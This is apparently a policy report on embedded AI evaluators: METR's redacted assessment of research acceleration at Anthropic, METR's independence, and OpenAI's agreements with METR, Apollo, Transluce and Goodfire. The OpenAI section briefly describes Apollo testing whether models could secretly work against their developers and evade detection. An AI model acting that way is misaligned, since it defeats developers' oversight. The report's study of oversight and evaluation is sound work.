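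Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers cannot repeat an evaluation that relies on a company's private records unless they have access to the same records.

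### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its first large report from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next, abilities could grow faster than outsiders can assess them. A company's public releases may not reveal this, because its employees can use a new model for months before anyone else hears of it.

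According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That adds up to about half a year of one person's time, far less than the New York Fed's teams spend in a year on one of the largest banks, although a bank has many more businesses to examine than Anthropic has.

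Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also shared unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

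Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed the score, and Anthropic has its own version. METR fitted a trend to Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025 and compared the slopes:

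speed-up = growth in score per year since October 2025 / growth in score per year before it

The result was 1.9, so Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

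When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

Including the unreleased models in the data made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the pace. This is fairly good evidence that METR learned something inside the company that it could not have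 learned outside.

METR then asked how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

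Employees also estimated in informal polls how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing useful. Without access to Anthropic's records, METR would have had little to check these estimates against.

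### The evidence that readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing its redactions. METR could share its most general conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

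METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. This report's table lists METR's main conclusions alongside the missing evidence, based on accounts by METR, Brinsa and Mowshowitz.

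| Question | What METR published | What readers could not check |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice as fast, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What do the benchmarks show? | 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the results of other methods | How unreleased models perform, since outsiders cannot run them |
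| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Perhaps 80 per cent, as a subjective estimate | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
| Will anything stop progress from speeding up further? | METR observed no bottleneck that would | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers could examine the benchmark argument in some detail and see how much it depended on METR's assumptions. On the last question, which matters most for what happens next, they had the answer but little of the reasoning, so they could examine much less.

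METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. When an inspector reports a simple fact, such as a broken seal on a container, readers only have to trust the inspector's honesty. Here they also had to trust METR's judgment on a question about which experts disagreed, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

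Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some of the redactions. If METR had published how the company speeds up its research, competitors could have copied the methods, worsening the problem METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's profits, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

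Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had proposed a higher standard, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing would also help companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately, and let outsiders judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly. Cotra thought METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, because careful readers could interpret the events about as well as its authors. The November report did not give readers enough evidence to do the same.

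Anthropic had a broader right to redact in this assessment than the one it announced in October. The work began two months before the announcement, and METR states that the company could redact "any non-public information". It is hard to tell how much more METR could have published under the narrower October terms. Anthropic's examples of what it could redact under those terms include model architecture but not research speed or training metrics, so a strict reading might have kept much of the evidence in the report. METR's next reports will be a better test of the new terms.

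Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the evidence without giving it to competitors. A subpoena would legally require access instead of relying on the company's permission, but it would cover only one set of documents. It might also make companies more careful about what they write down or show to evaluators. This effect would be smaller if a government body with secure offices regularly read the full version of each report.

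### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's own risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, with a private version that evaluators can read. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

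METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate, but a reader might have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider can correct this kind of wording only by reading the private version.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its larger assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's findings and Anthropic's written policy that the company had already passed its threshold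 for "dramatic acceleration".

A threshold of this kind works only if somebody notices when the company reaches it. Anthropic set the threshold, chose the measurements and judged the result, and its estimate fell just short of the threshold, which was convenient for the company. That doesn't show bad faith, since the evidence was uncertain and METR itself only found a crossing plausible. But a second reviewer is useful when a small difference in an estimate decides whether a warning is triggered.

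METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its employees, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it.

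The May review also criticized Anthropic for overlooking a speed-up in research that falls short of full automation. METR investigated this in the autumn. An inspector who returns can follow up on a weakness found earlier, which isn't possible in a single week of testing before a launch.

METR published two versions of the May review. The first covered Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the second covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make in response. METR advised readers to use the first. Keeping both let the public see what Anthropic had originally argued, which is easily lost when an inspected party revises its work after seeing the criticism.

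### Doubts about METR's independence

The critic SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough for its role. Gyges points to social ties between METR and the companies, its small staff of about 35, the free computing credits it receives, and the companies' power to revoke its access.

The social ties are the hardest to assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules don't cover friendships, shared beliefs or hopes of a later job, and familiarity alone can make inspectors too deferential, as David Beim found at the New York Fed. The best evidence in METR's favour is its published work. METR told readers that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, that a threshold might have been crossed and that most of its best evidence was missing. A captured inspector would have had little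 reason to write any of this. But METR agreed with the company both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, and outsiders had only part of the evidence to judge whether it was right.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on risk assessments and given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The free tokens therefore support much of METR's work, which is in tension with Anthropic's own rule against operational dependence. This would be fairly easy to fix. A foundation could pay for the tokens, for instance.

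METR's small staff limits what it can examine. Six people are about a sixth of its workforce, and METR has since agreed to work at OpenAI too. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office and partners with Britain's AI Security Institute. If the same few dozen people advise governments and inspect companies, a mistake in their thinking could spread to everyone who relies on them. Adding evaluators with different backgrounds would reduce this risk more than enlarging METR would.

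Gyges's point about revocable access is the strongest because none of METR's safeguards addresses it. METR controls its methods and conclusions, can publish without a veto and can criticise redactions in public. But Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it, leaving METR with no legal way to regain access. Public promises offer some protection, since Anthropic would have to explain why it had removed an inspector it had praised. Anthropic could avoid that embarrassment by keeping METR on but declining more of its requests, which outsiders would notice only if METR told them.

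### Whether evaluators are a leak risk

Companies sometimes hesitate to admit evaluators because evaluators might fail to protect company secrets. METR's experience gives this argument some support. In August METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems earlier in the year. In March somebody stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet, and ran up a large bill on publicly available models. In May attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake.

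METR and its security consultants believe that the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR still called the incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents show that an evaluator attracts attackers and can make ordinary mistakes. They happened before METR began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. The account comes from METR, but an organization trying to hide its weaknesses would be unlikely to publish an account of attacks that did no serious harm.

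Embedding can reduce the danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside a company can see more under stronger security controls. An evaluator who reads training records on a company laptop doesn't need to keep a copy on a nonprofit's servers, where the May attackers were looking. The company can also log what the laptop opens and cut off its access. Evaluators will still know what the records contained after they leave, so these controls protect the files better than the information in them.

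Anthropic's employees, suppliers and cloud providers are already exposed to thousands of its secrets, so six more people add somewhat to an existing risk. The incidents are a good reason to require secure equipment and limit what evaluators take away, but not to refuse access altogether. Anthropic evidently agreed, because it let METR in after METR had disclosed the incidents.

### OpenAI's four assessors

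On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources it needs for an agreed task. These can include source code, training data, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and conversations with researchers.

METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. METR can set its own priorities and run experiments on saved copies of the model, but only within that run. The IAEA is in a similar position in a nuclear weapon state, where inspectors choose freely from a list that the state controls. If the worst problem arose in a different run, METR would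 not see it. But METR can test the model itself, which it did not do in its work on research speed at Anthropic.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is the easiest to disprove, since one clear example would be enough, but it is much harder to prove because attempts could have gone unnoticed.

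Cotra is sceptical of building assessments around claims like these, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify and that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should investigate open questions and produce new evidence. Apollo's claims are more specific than the ones Cotra criticises, which answers part of the objection. But a list of claims still affects where the inspector looks, so anything nobody thought to list can go unexamined. METR's freedom to choose its own searches at OpenAI may partly make up for this.

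Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some wish to stay independent, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI would have a conflict of interest when inspecting it.

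The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Laptops, offices and tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data, records and researchers for the agreed assessment |
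| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

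OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true but argues they fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors do not have employee-level access. That seems right, since an assessor has to stay within the agreed scope, whereas an employee on OpenAI's safety team can follow a worrying result from one project into another. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily.

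The rule that OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely for being unfavourable is useful but hard to enforce. The evidence behind an embarrassing finding is often confidential, so the company can give a legitimate reason for removing it. Apollo can then explain how the removal weakens its conclusions, much as METR could in November. But METR's experience shows that an inspector can be completely open about redactions and still leave readers unable to check its work.

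GovAI recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. Four months of evaluation at OpenAI is a start, but it would miss a model trained in the fifth month. Escalation matters too, because none of the terms in the table obliges either company to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo itself warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on development decisions. In the first section's terms, the evaluators have raised the chance of detecting a problem, but whether anyone acts on it still depends mostly on the company.

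### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press describes the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

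Part of the dispute concerns METR. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes working with an outside evaluator can still send it something the company's rules forbid, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets worth billions of dollars. But a company can also enforce a vague rule selectively against people whose disclosures it dislikes. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the policy required and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches before. They cannot rely on OpenAI's investigation to settle it, because OpenAI was a party to the dispute.

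The dismissals can affect inspections even if OpenAI was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may decide it is safer to answer an evaluator's question narrowly, or to ask a lawyer first.

Evaluators rely heavily on conversations with employees because they do not know what a company has in its files. A training run leaves far more records than six people can read, and an employee can tell evaluators which records matter, which test result surprised the team, and which explanation nobody inside the company believes. JPMorgan's examiners missed the London Whale trades partly because nobody at the bank told them how much the portfolio had grown. Anthropic employees who disagreed about the causes of the company's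 speed-up helped METR understand it.

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no record, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a published remark might reveal a secret. But it gives OpenAI a reason to ask where the information came from, and a small team may have only one or two people who could have supplied it.

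Clearer rules would protect both OpenAI and its employees. The company could state in writing what employees may tell an assessor and through which channels, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Employees could then cite the rules in a dispute, and the company could still act against a real leak. An assessor could also ask to interview employees without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and report publicly if the company refused.
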